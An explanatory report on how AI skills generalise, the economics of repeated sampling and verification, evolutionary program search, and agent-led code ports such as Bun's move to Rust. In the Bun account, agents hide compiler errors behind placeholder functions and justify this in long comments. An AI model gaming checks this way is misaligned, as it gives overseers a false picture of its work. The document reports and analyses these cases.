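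Further training can also erase a skill. Tsiokos took three networks that added correctly on all 1,555 test sequences and trained them further on prediction alone. After a single update with the usual training method, they got 393, 5 and 518 sequences right. Much smaller updates did far less damage, and continuing to train the networks on addition as well largely preserved the skill. If large models behave the same way, heavy training on one kind of work could make a model worse at another kind that the company had stopped training it on.

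It is very uncertain whether this result applies to frontier models. Tsiokos used one family of games and three runs for each condition, and a frontier model is roughly 100 million times larger than the networks tested. More importantly, these networks had no earlier training and only one task to learn. A frontier model is trained on thousands of different tasks that involve addition, which puts much more pressure on it to learn a general method. The version of the game in which every slot mattered supports this, because the broader task produced a broader skill.

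In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training Claude on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

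The same kind of model can therefore generalise narrowly or broadly depending on what the training teaches. But the experiment tested conduct rather than ability. If a model can already give good ethical advice, training may only have to make it act on that advice. Teaching a model a skill it lacks could be much harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did no better at Brainfuck when given written advice.

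### A measure of how much one skill helps another

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical account of uneven training. Training can make only a limited number of changes to a model's weights, and each skill improves fastest when the weights move in a certain direction. If Cᵢ is the model's level at skill i, that direction is the gradient ∇Cᵢ. The coupling between two skills is

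κ = (∇Cᵢ · ∇Cⱼ) / (‖∇Cᵢ‖ ‖∇Cⱼ‖)

The coupling is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a small step of training raises a model's programming score by one point, and the model's planning score is equally sensitive to changes in the weights. If the coupling is 0.8, the planning score rises by 0.8 points without any training on planning. If it is 0, the planning score stays the same, and if it is −0.3, the planning score falls by 0.3 points.

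Shu and Wei prove that the gaps between a model's skills widen when a few skills receive most of the effective training. They predict that enlarging a model without broadening what it trains on will leave its skills uneven. The proof assumes that each skill grows roughly in proportion to its share of the training, which makes the result less informative. They report no measurements, and the results would depend on which tests define a skill.

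The coupling is still a useful way to state the disagreement. Sutskever's view implies that the coupling is low between the skills companies train and most others, so each new skill needs its own practice. If it were usually high, companies could leave most skills untrained and still see them improve. Researchers could estimate the coupling in an open model by training briefly on one skill and measuring the change in others, although the value may shift as training continues.

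### An experiment that could decide the question

A company with a frontier model could test directly whether skill carries over. It would give four copies of one pretrained model the same total amount of reinforcement learning. The first copy would train on 10 kinds of task, the second on 100 and the third on 1,000, with no games or grid puzzles among them. The fourth copy's training would include many such games. The company would then test all four on games that people wrote after the training ended.

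If skill carries over, scores should rise from the first copy to the third, and the fourth should have only a small lead. If targeted preparation explains the recent results, the first three should all do about as badly as the models of early 2026. All four copies need the same total amount of practice, because otherwise a higher score might reflect more training. It would also be worth training the first three copies on the games afterwards and counting how many attempts each one needs, because earlier practice could help a model learn a new kind of task much faster even if it starts badly.

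University researchers could afford this with small models, but might miss an effect that appears only in large ones. They could also test finished models by changing the games' format one feature at a time, for example by using hexagonal cells or adding an opponent. If a model's score collapsed at the first change while people's scores barely moved, the model had probably learned the format. A gradual decline would be a fairly encouraging answer to Marcus's question about robustness.

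ARC-AGI-4 will be a less controlled test. Low scores at launch would not be very informative, because its designers are looking for tasks that current models can't do. A high score would be much better evidence of adaptation than anything available now if the model had finished training before anyone outside the foundation knew the format.

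## What speed and low cost can buy

A developer can try to compensate for a model's poor generalisation by having it make many attempts. Models write faster than people, run day and night, and can be copied to work in parallel, so they can be useful even when much of their work is wasted. But the best models are not especially cheap by the hour, and extra attempts help only if there is some way to recognise a good one.

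### Speed, price and numbers

Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens a second at its highest level of effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is about 77 words a second. A person who types 40 words a minute would need almost two hours to type what the model writes in one minute. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, for twice the price.

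However, the model reasons before it answers, and typically takes 232 seconds to start its answer. A 750-word answer therefore takes the model about four minutes and the typist 19. Including the delay reduces the model's speed advantage from 116 times to about five times, though the typist would presumably need time to think too.

Whole tasks take longer. On the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which include office work, programming and scientific research, Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. That is about $36 for each hour of running time, which is more than many people earn, so any saving depends on how much the model gets done in that hour. A person paid $60 an hour would cost $480 for a task that takes them a full eight-hour day, about 18 times the model's average cost, but only $20 for a task that takes them 20 minutes, which is less than the model's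 average.

Other models cost far less. Meta's small model costs 14 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

| Model, November 2026 | Intelligence Index | Price per million tokens written | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $40 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | – | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.50 | $0.41 |
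| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.50 | $0.14 |

The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task. Haiku and Ember have the same token prices and the same score, but Haiku costs almost three times as much per task. Fable's tokens cost 80 times as much as Ember's, and its tasks cost 190 times as much.

An agent also reads far more than it writes, because it rereads the growing record of its work at every step. Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens during the tests and wrote 275 million. The reading would have cost about $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million tokens, compared with $11,000 for the writing. Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million for text that its computers have already processed and stored, and long agent runs are affordable largely because of this discount. If all the reading had qualified, it would have cost less than $6,000.

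Costs are also falling quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put the new model's cost at $0.72 per task, compared with $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored five points lower. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on a loosely defined engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each doing part of the job. A thousand agents running without a break work 168,000 hours a week, as much as 4,200 people working 40 hours each. At Fable's $36 an hour, the agents would cost about $6 million, compared with $10 million for the people at $60 an hour. That is a smaller saving than one would expect from the token prices, and a sensible company would give most of the work to cheaper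 models. The company also wouldn't have to recruit the agents, and it could stop them all when the job is done.

### Why inefficient training can still pay

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel explains why inefficient training may not matter much commercially. He imagines a person who has to read every public project on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because it would take most of a lifetime and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company can give a model the same training in much less time and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

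Suppose teaching a model a skill costs F, having a person do the task once costs h, and having the model do it, including any checking, costs m. The training pays for itself after N uses:

N = F / (h − m)

For example, suppose it costs $20 million to teach a model to prepare a certain kind of legal filing. A lawyer's assistant prepares one for $200 and the model does it for $50, so each filing saves $150 and the company recovers the training cost after about 133,000 filings. After 10 million, the training has cost $2 per filing. This is the same as for an assistant who costs $20,000 to train and prepares 10,000 filings over a career, even though the model's training cost a thousand times as much in total.

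Even if training were ten times less efficient and cost $200 million, it would break even after 1.3 million filings. But if lawyers need only 5,000 of these filings a year, the $20 million version takes 27 years to pay off. Patel therefore makes the argument for common tasks, and notes that some jobs bring problems every day that no company could have trained for in advance. Weak generalisation makes rare skills expensive because each must recover its full training cost from its own use. If skills carried over well, a rare skill could share that cost with common ones.

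Companies also replace models quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. A company can reuse the practice tasks and expert examples for the next model, but it has to pay for at least some of the computing again. It may therefore need the 133,000 filings within months.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Cheap output also lets a user ask for the same thing many times and keep an attempt that passes a check, which researchers call repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

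1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20. The chance reaches 95% at 59 attempts and 99% at 90. A model that would be useless for a single attempt can therefore be dependable over many, provided there is a way to identify a successful one.

Checking usually costs money too. Let c be the price of one attempt and v the price of checking it. If the user makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first success, it takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a success is

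(c + v) / p

The table applies this to a cheap model and an expensive one. The prices per attempt are those of Muse Ember and Claude Fable 5.2, and the success rates are invented. A check costs one cent if an automatic test does it, and $10 if a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on it.

| | Price of an attempt | Success rate | Cost of a success, program checks | Cost of a success, person checks |
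|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $0.14 | 5% | $3.00 | $202.80 |
| Expensive model | $26.54 | 60% | $44.25 | $60.90 |

The cheap model costs far less per success when a program checks the work, even though it fails 19 times out of 20, but the expensive model costs less when a person does the checking. Checking accounts for $200 of the cheap model's $202.80, so even a free model would save only $2.80. The reviewer would also spend more than three hours on average rejecting bad attempts, and anyone who could do the task faster than that would do better not to use the model.

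Low-priced output is therefore worth most where checking is also cheap, which fits Greenblatt's view that models do best on tasks that are easy to check. Where checking is expensive, a higher success rate is worth more than a lower price. Doubling the cheap model's success rate from 5% to 10% would halve the cost of each success, whoever does the checking.

### When the check makes mistakes

The formulas so far assume that the check is always right. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

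p / (p + (1 − p) f)

If a model makes 10,000 attempts and 5% succeed, 500 answers are right and 9,500 are wrong. A verifier with a false-acceptance rate of 1% accepts 95 of the wrong answers, so 500 of the 595 accepted answers (84%) are right. At a rate of 10%, it accepts 950 wrong answers, and 34% of the accepted answers are right. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept no more than about 0.3% of the wrong ones. Making more attempts does not improve these percentages, because accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

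Hard problems make this worse. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 9% of the answers accepted by the same verifier are correct, compared with 84% before. If the model can never succeed, every accepted answer is wrong, but a user who keeps trying until one passes will eventually get one. At a false-acceptance rate of 1%, there is a 95% chance of this happening within 299 attempts.

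A poor verifier can still save money as a first filter. In the example with the cheap model, an automatic test that wrongly accepts 10% of bad attempts would cut the number of attempts a person must review for each good one from 20 to about three, and the cost per success from about $203 to $32.

It is tempting to add a second verifier. Two checks that each accept 10% of wrong answers would together accept only 1%, but only if they make their mistakes independently. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, cite a study of nine different models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

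n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

Nine judges are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent judges. A thousand would be equivalent to fewer than three. Adding more models to check each other's work helps much less than one would expect from their number.

### Why attempts fail together

Attempts by one model aren't independent in practice either, at least to someone who doesn't know how hard each problem is for the model. Suppose a model averages 5% on each of two sets of problems. In the first set, it has a 5% chance on every problem, so 59 attempts per problem solve about 95% of them. In the second, it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, so 59 attempts per problem solve only about 50%.

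After 20 failed attempts at a problem in the second set, the chance that it belongs to the solvable half falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that the next attempt will succeed from 5% to about 1%. Someone who budgeted for 59 attempts would be wise to stop early and change something.

Bay and Yearick looked for the source of the correlation in records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, attempting 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. Rerunning a problem in a new session hardly changed the model's success rate on it and produced a correlation of only 0.0007. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of about 0.40. The simple formula therefore works well for a given problem as long as p is that problem's own success rate, but it gives an upper limit when p is an average over many problems.

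The limit can be far too optimistic. Bay and Yearick also reanalysed a 2024 experiment in which Brown and colleagues had models attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Llama-3-8B succeeded on 27% of its attempts at the harder problems. If its chance of success had been 27% on every problem, it would have solved 98% of them with 13 attempts at each, the same share it actually solved with 10,000.

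When a set includes many problems that a model hardly ever solves, the unsolved share falls more slowly with repeated attempts, following a power law. If the success rate were the same for every problem, each halving of the unsolved share would take the same number of extra attempts. Under a power law, each halving instead multiplies the number of attempts needed by a fixed factor. For instance, if the unsolved share after k attempts is proportional to 1/√k, halving it takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes 16 times the original number.

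If p is zero, more attempts don't help, because the chance that all k of them fail, (1 − 0)ᵏ, is always 1. The only remedy is to raise p, perhaps with a better model, a hint, or a tool. GPT-5.4, for example, went from solving none of the Whitespace problems to solving all of them once it could run its code. Problems where p is zero may be common. About half of the models' shortfall on Google's test of easy questions came from questions they never got right, so sampling more often would probably fix only the other half.

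Training can also push p to zero. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 40% to 80% but lowers its chance on another from 2% to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt nearly doubles, from 21% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the model would almost always have solved both before training, and now it can solve only one. The paper recommends reporting results for several numbers of attempts, since a company that plans to make many attempts at each problem may prefer the model with the lower single-attempt score.

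### Finding the right answer in the pile

Researchers have used repeated sampling for years, mostly on tasks where a program could check the answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) traces the standard measure, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, to 2021 work on code by Chen and colleagues. In 2022, Li and colleagues produced competition-level programs by generating a very large number of candidates and filtering them.

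Without a reliable checker, the usual method is to take a vote and return the most common answer. This works well when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right one can then win with far less than half of the votes. But if the most common answer is wrong, more attempts make it more likely to win. Bay and Yearick found that voting stopped improving at about 64 attempts in the records of the small Llama model, while the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising.

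*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) later found the same gap with a more elaborate way of choosing, which used a trained verifier to help pick from the answers. Raising the number of attempts from 8 to 16 produced many more right answers, but the method hardly ever picked them.

| Model or test | Attempts per problem | At least one right answer | Chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
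| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 256 | 88% | 45% |
| Formal geometry, harder set | 8 | 60.3% | 37.9% |
| Formal geometry, harder set | 16 | 68.9% | 38.0% |

In the geometry study, using a larger model to write the answers raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by 2.8 percentage points. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

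The models in these experiments are all small or old, so the percentages don't measure how well a frontier model chooses among its own answers. Better models should narrow the gap, since they are right more often to begin with and probably judge answers better. But voting will still fail on any problem where their most common answer is wrong.

### Search that builds on earlier attempts

Repeated sampling discards every failed attempt, even those that were nearly right, whereas evolutionary program search keeps the best ones and asks the model to improve them. The best-known such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that it maintains a collection of candidate programs. A language model proposes changes to them, a scoring function evaluates each new version, and the best versions become the starting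 point for later rounds. The model's weights don't change, so all the progress is stored in the collection.

A search that keeps each improvement it finds can need far fewer attempts than independent sampling. Suppose a program needs five separate improvements, and the model has a 5% chance of finding the next one on each attempt. Getting all five in a single independent attempt would take about 3.2 million tries on average, because the chance of success is 0.05⁵. If the search can keep each improvement, it needs about 20 attempts for each, or 100 in total. This requires a score that rises with every improvement. If the score stays at zero until all five are in place, the search has no way to identify which changes to keep, so it does no better than independent sampling.

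AlphaEvolve followed FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports that FunSearch could evolve only a single Python function, while AlphaEvolve can change any block of code and gets richer feedback. In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on many difficult mathematical problems.

By 2026, the method had become cheap enough for almost anyone to use. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for a total of $28. The records were listed on Packomania, a website that collects the best known ways of packing circles into a container. The whole system is one Python script. It calls a model once per round to rewrite the current best program, and a separate program verifies the result. Unlike AlphaEvolve, it keeps no collection of earlier programs and uses no distributed computing.

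In that experiment, the model rewrote a program and the program placed the circles using standard numerical methods, so each did what it was good at. *ImprovEvolve* takes this division of labour further by building a classical technique called basin-hopping into the search, which repeatedly shakes up a solution, improves the result through small adjustments and continues from there. The paper argues that models have trouble writing a good optimisation program all at once, and reports better solutions when the request is built around basin-hopping.

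Packing circles is close to ideal for such a search. A computer can measure a packing almost instantly, slightly better packings get slightly better scores, and the records are public. The same is true of the problem in the paper on Zarankiewicz numbers, where the goal is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden pattern. These records are real discoveries, but they come from the kind of problem where models' speed and low cost help most.

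It is less clear how much of the success is due to evolution and how much to making many attempts. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) compared the two on the problem of fitting an equation to data. Each method could generate 200 programs, either in one long evolutionary run, in up to ten shorter runs, or by sampling at random from several models. Runs with a naive prompt never improved on the starting program in either of two tasks. All the other methods improved on it substantially, and on the harder task it made little difference how the evolutionary runs divided up the programs. In this experiment, a good prompt mattered at least as much as the search method.

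Comparisons with AlphaEvolve itself are harder. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reran several competing systems with equal budgets but could only quote AlphaEvolve's published results, because Google has not released a version that outsiders can run under the same conditions.

Searching hard for a high score also magnifies any fault in the scoring. In the least-squares experiment, the programs ran in parallel and slowed each other down, which made the scores noisy. The highest of 200 noisy scores tends to belong to a lucky program, so the researchers warn against using those scores for the final choice and retest the candidates separately. *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems for comparing search methods, guards against a worse fault, in which a program changes how it is measured. The model may edit only four functions, and a separate evaluator recalculates every solution's score when the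 search ends.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe and greatly improved its score, but by the end it had added complicated machinery. The gains were smaller on separate test data than during the search. The researchers also had to spend a lot of time building and revising the environment in which AlphaEvolve worked. Similarly, the $28 cost of the circle-packing records doesn't include the time people spent writing the script, the starting program and the verifier.

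## Regenerating code instead of refining it

When a program becomes unreliable or hard to change, its programmers can repair it or rewrite it. For decades the usual advice was to repair it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes the best-known version of this advice, from 2000, in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make".

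Writing code was expensive, and a team that repaired its program kept its understanding of it. Old code also contains many small corrections for situations that nobody foresaw, and a rewrite can easily lose them. Rewrites also took far longer than planned. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes a typical one that a team expects to finish in nine months. After nine months, about six months of work remain, because colleagues have kept adding features to the old version. If every month of rewriting brings 0.4 months' worth of new features to copy, the whole job takes

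9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 months

A team that rewrites 30 times as fast would need about nine days, and new features would add little more than 1% to the work. Speed therefore removes one old objection to rewriting and a low price removes another, but the objection about understanding remains because people still have to read the new code.

### Four practices with different risks

Programmers use "rewriting" for several practices, which differ in how much a model has to work out for itself.

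A *port* translates a program into another programming language and keeps its design. The old code specifies almost everything the new code should do. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, an essay by a developer of the RavenDB database, compares porting to a tool that Microsoft shipped in 2005 for converting Java programs into C#. The comparison understates what agents did in recent ports, where they also had to work out things the old code left unstated, but a port still requires few new ideas.

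A *replica* behaves like an existing program but has its own design. Agents can often run the original and compare results, but they have to decide how to organise the new code.

A programmer can also *regenerate a component*, which means deleting one part of a program and having a model write it again from a description and tests. A port normally happens once, but a programmer could regenerate the same component every month.

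*Throwaway tools* carry the least risk. The programmer Simon Willison had Claude build a small web service, partly to find out how much memory such a service would need. He found that it needed 192 to 256 megabytes, and after that it hardly mattered whether anyone could maintain the code.

A successful port is therefore weak evidence that a model can replicate a product, and a useful throwaway tool is almost no evidence that it can port software or replicate a product.

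### What agents have rewritten

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar port of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent. Stephen Toub of Microsoft led that project and considers it unaffordable before agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini's agents wrote a replica of a C compiler, a program that turns code written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay covers two more projects, which he measured against existing products that he does not name.

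| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent | C compiler | Greenblatt's two projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Port | Port | Replica | Replicas, roughly |
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 100,000 lines of Rust | Not given |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | Two weeks | Not given |
| AI bill | $165,000 | $120,000 | Just under $20,000 | Not given |
| Specification | The old code and a porting guide | The old code | A short outline, and compatibility with the GCC compiler | Existing products and chosen measures of progress |
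| Verifier | Over a million checks in Bun's test suite | Automated tests and human review | Test suites, real programs and GCC | Tests and benchmarks |
| What people did | One engineer ran and corrected the process | One engineer led, and teammates reviewed and connected the new code to other products | One researcher built the tests and the agents' working environment | One to two hours of written guidance, then reminders |

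These are the developers' own accounts of projects they chose to publicise. Sumner and Carlini work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. The accounts are good evidence of what agents can do under favourable conditions, but not of how often such projects succeed.

### Bun in 11 days

Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun kept leaking memory and sometimes crashed. In Zig, programmers must specify where the program releases each piece of memory. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same piece twice, it may crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the port, with no time to improve anything else, so he would never have done it by hand.

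Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then traced how long the program needed each piece of memory, information the Zig code did not contain. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he set agents to work on the rest. Within about two minutes they were disrupting each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible and divided 64 agents among four copies of the code. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

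None of this first draft worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders, then wrote long comments to justify it. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. When the agents first ran the full test suite on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

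The agents therefore spent most of the 11 days refining. They wrote one version and repaired it in thousands of small steps, much as in the earlier document converter example. They could do this because Bun's tests are in TypeScript, which both the old and the new Bun can run, so the old tests worked on the new program without changes. Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

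When Sumner found a mistake, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. Corrections do not carry over to an agent's next session, so fixing one file by hand would have helped only with that file. Changing the instructions works around a model's inability to learn on the job, but it requires a person who can notice and describe the pattern behind a mistake.

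The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version and runs 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. After 2,000 builds of a sample project, it used 609 megabytes of memory, while the old version used 6,745. Part of this improvement came from later work on memory leaks, although Sumner says an earlier attempt at the same work in Zig failed because the language made it too risky.

### Porting in small steps

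GitHub's team ported its program one component at a time within the working product and shipped 135 releases along the way, according to Engineer's Codex. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. Sumner had avoided this approach because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. But it lets users try each new component before the next one arrives, which can reveal problems that the tests miss.

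Toub estimates that he spent about three weeks on GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime to Rust, and he thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. His colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other products, so Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says headlines that one engineer did the port for $120,000 are true only in a narrow sense.

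People can also steer a port much more closely. In February 2026, Willison quoted an account of porting part of the Ladybird web browser. The developer chose what to port and in what order, gave the agents hundreds of small prompts, and required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions. The port produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, or about 1,800 a day. Bun's rate was nearly 49,000 a day, although the projects used different models.

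*From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a port of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python, guided by public tests of coding agents. The port is 16 times shorter and may score as well as the original on those tests, but the scores can't show whether it has lost anything the tests don't use.

After the Bun port, Willison quoted the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not. Hashimoto is probably right about programs with tests as thorough as Bun's.

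### Building a compiler without the old code

Carlini gave his agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, no internet access and only a general outline of the compiler. They worked through nearly 2,000 sessions, each time picking up whatever task seemed most obvious. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build well-known programs, and added tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. He also had to design around the agents' limitations. For example, they would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them.

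While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each of the 16 agents could work on a different one. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the new compiler's share of the files. If it failed, further splits narrowed down the cause. This let each agent look for different bugs.

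Agents may do well partly because work is easy to divide, and not only because it is easy to check. Anyone could check whether the kernel ran, but 16 agents did no better than one until Carlini found a way to divide the problem.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but it could not replace GCC. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. It also relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PC processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Towards the end of the project, new features and repairs frequently broke existing functions, and Carlini could not get the agents to fix several of the remaining problems.

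Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so newer models might well do better. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

Greenblatt chose projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and he estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, or at most a third of the work needed. One result came close to a large commercial program or beat it in some respects, but lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code, though Greenblatt has since found methods that he thinks would make it mostly acceptable.

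The agents also tended to stop too early and choose poor priorities. Greenblatt reminded them to keep going and clean up their code, although he had already included both in his instructions. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would help a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

### When a fresh version costs less than repairs

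A small model can show when it pays to regenerate a component. Suppose that the component needs n changes and that each edit costs e. Each edit also breaks an average of b other things. Each of those needs another edit, which may break something in turn, so one change takes 1 + b + b² + … edits. If b is less than 1, this adds up to 1 / (1 − b), and refining costs

n × e / (1 − b)

Each change takes 1.25 edits if b is 0.2, two if it is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If b reaches 1, the repairs never end, as when the model in Sutskever's example keeps alternating between two bugs.

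To regenerate the component, a programmer adds the changes to its description and asks for new versions until one passes the tests. If each version costs g, including running the tests, and passes with probability p, a passing version costs g / p on average. Reviewing it costs r. The new version may still get h untested behaviours wrong, and each of these costs d to find and repair once people are using it. Regenerating therefore costs

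g / p + r + h × d

In this example, which uses invented but plausible prices, a component of 2,000 lines needs ten changes. Each edit costs $30, mostly for a programmer's time, and has a 50% chance of breaking something else. A new version costs $40 to generate and passes the tests 25% of the time. A programmer paid $60 an hour reviews 400 lines an hour, so reviewing all 2,000 lines costs $300. Users rely on 20 of the component's behaviours, and the tests cover 18 of them. A new version has a 10% chance of getting each of the other two wrong, and each mistake costs $200.

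Refining then costs 10 × $30 / 0.5, or $600. Regenerating costs $500 in total: $160 for a passing version, $300 for the review and an average of $40 for untested mistakes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Refining | Regenerating |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | $600 | $500 |
| Only two changes | $120 | $500 |
| Tidy code, where 20% of edits break something | $375 | $500 |
| Tangled code, where 90% of edits break something | $3,000 | $500 |
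| Tests cover only 10 of the 20 behaviours | $600 | $660 |
| Users rely on 20 more behaviours that no test covers | $600 | $900 |
| Nobody reviews the new version | $600 | $200 |
| Program five times as large, regenerated as a whole | $600 | $206,500 |
| Program five times as large, each part regenerated and tested separately | $600 | $2,500 |

Refining costs $60 per change, so regenerating becomes cheaper at nine changes. This holds only if the tests cover at least 14 of the 20 behaviours. Better tests will reject more of the new versions, but each rejection costs only $40, compared with $200 for a mistake that reaches users.

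Program size matters most. If each of five parts has a 25% chance of being right, all five will be right in only about one version in a thousand, so nobody builds a large program by regenerating all of it until one version passes. Sumner's agents wrote one draft and repaired it, while GitHub's team replaced one component at a time. A programmer who needs to change only one well-separated part can regenerate just that part for $500.

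The model makes editing look better than it is by assuming that someone immediately notices everything an edit breaks. But it also favours regenerating, because it treats each new version as an independent attempt. If the description leaves out a requirement, every version will probably leave it out too. Some code is also harder for a language model than the rest. When Airbnb used one to convert its old tests to a new format, 75% of the files took four hours and most of the others took four more days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI*. Engineers then needed a week to finish the last 3%.

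### Review becomes the bottleneck

Review is the largest cost of regenerating in the example, and it grows with every line. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read GitHub's 800,000 lines. At $60 an hour, that would cost $120,000, the same as the AI bill. Jovanović notes that no human read all of it.

In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), Bas Brekelmans of Microsoft describes a day in October when nine engineers approved 1,211 pull requests, about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day. Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on risky changes and those on which the reviewers disagreed.

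The RavenDB developer argues in the "Million AI Monkeys" essay that unreviewed code is now worth almost nothing, while reviewed code is worth as much as ever. Programmers used to check code as they wrote it, so writing and verifying were almost the same task. Now they are separate, and verifying has not become easier the way writing has.

Agents can also do the reviewing. For every agent that wrote code for Bun, at least two others looked for reasons to reject it. They saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewing agent found a memory error before anyone ran into it. The new code scheduled another library to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately. It compiled and looked reasonable, but it would have released the same memory twice.

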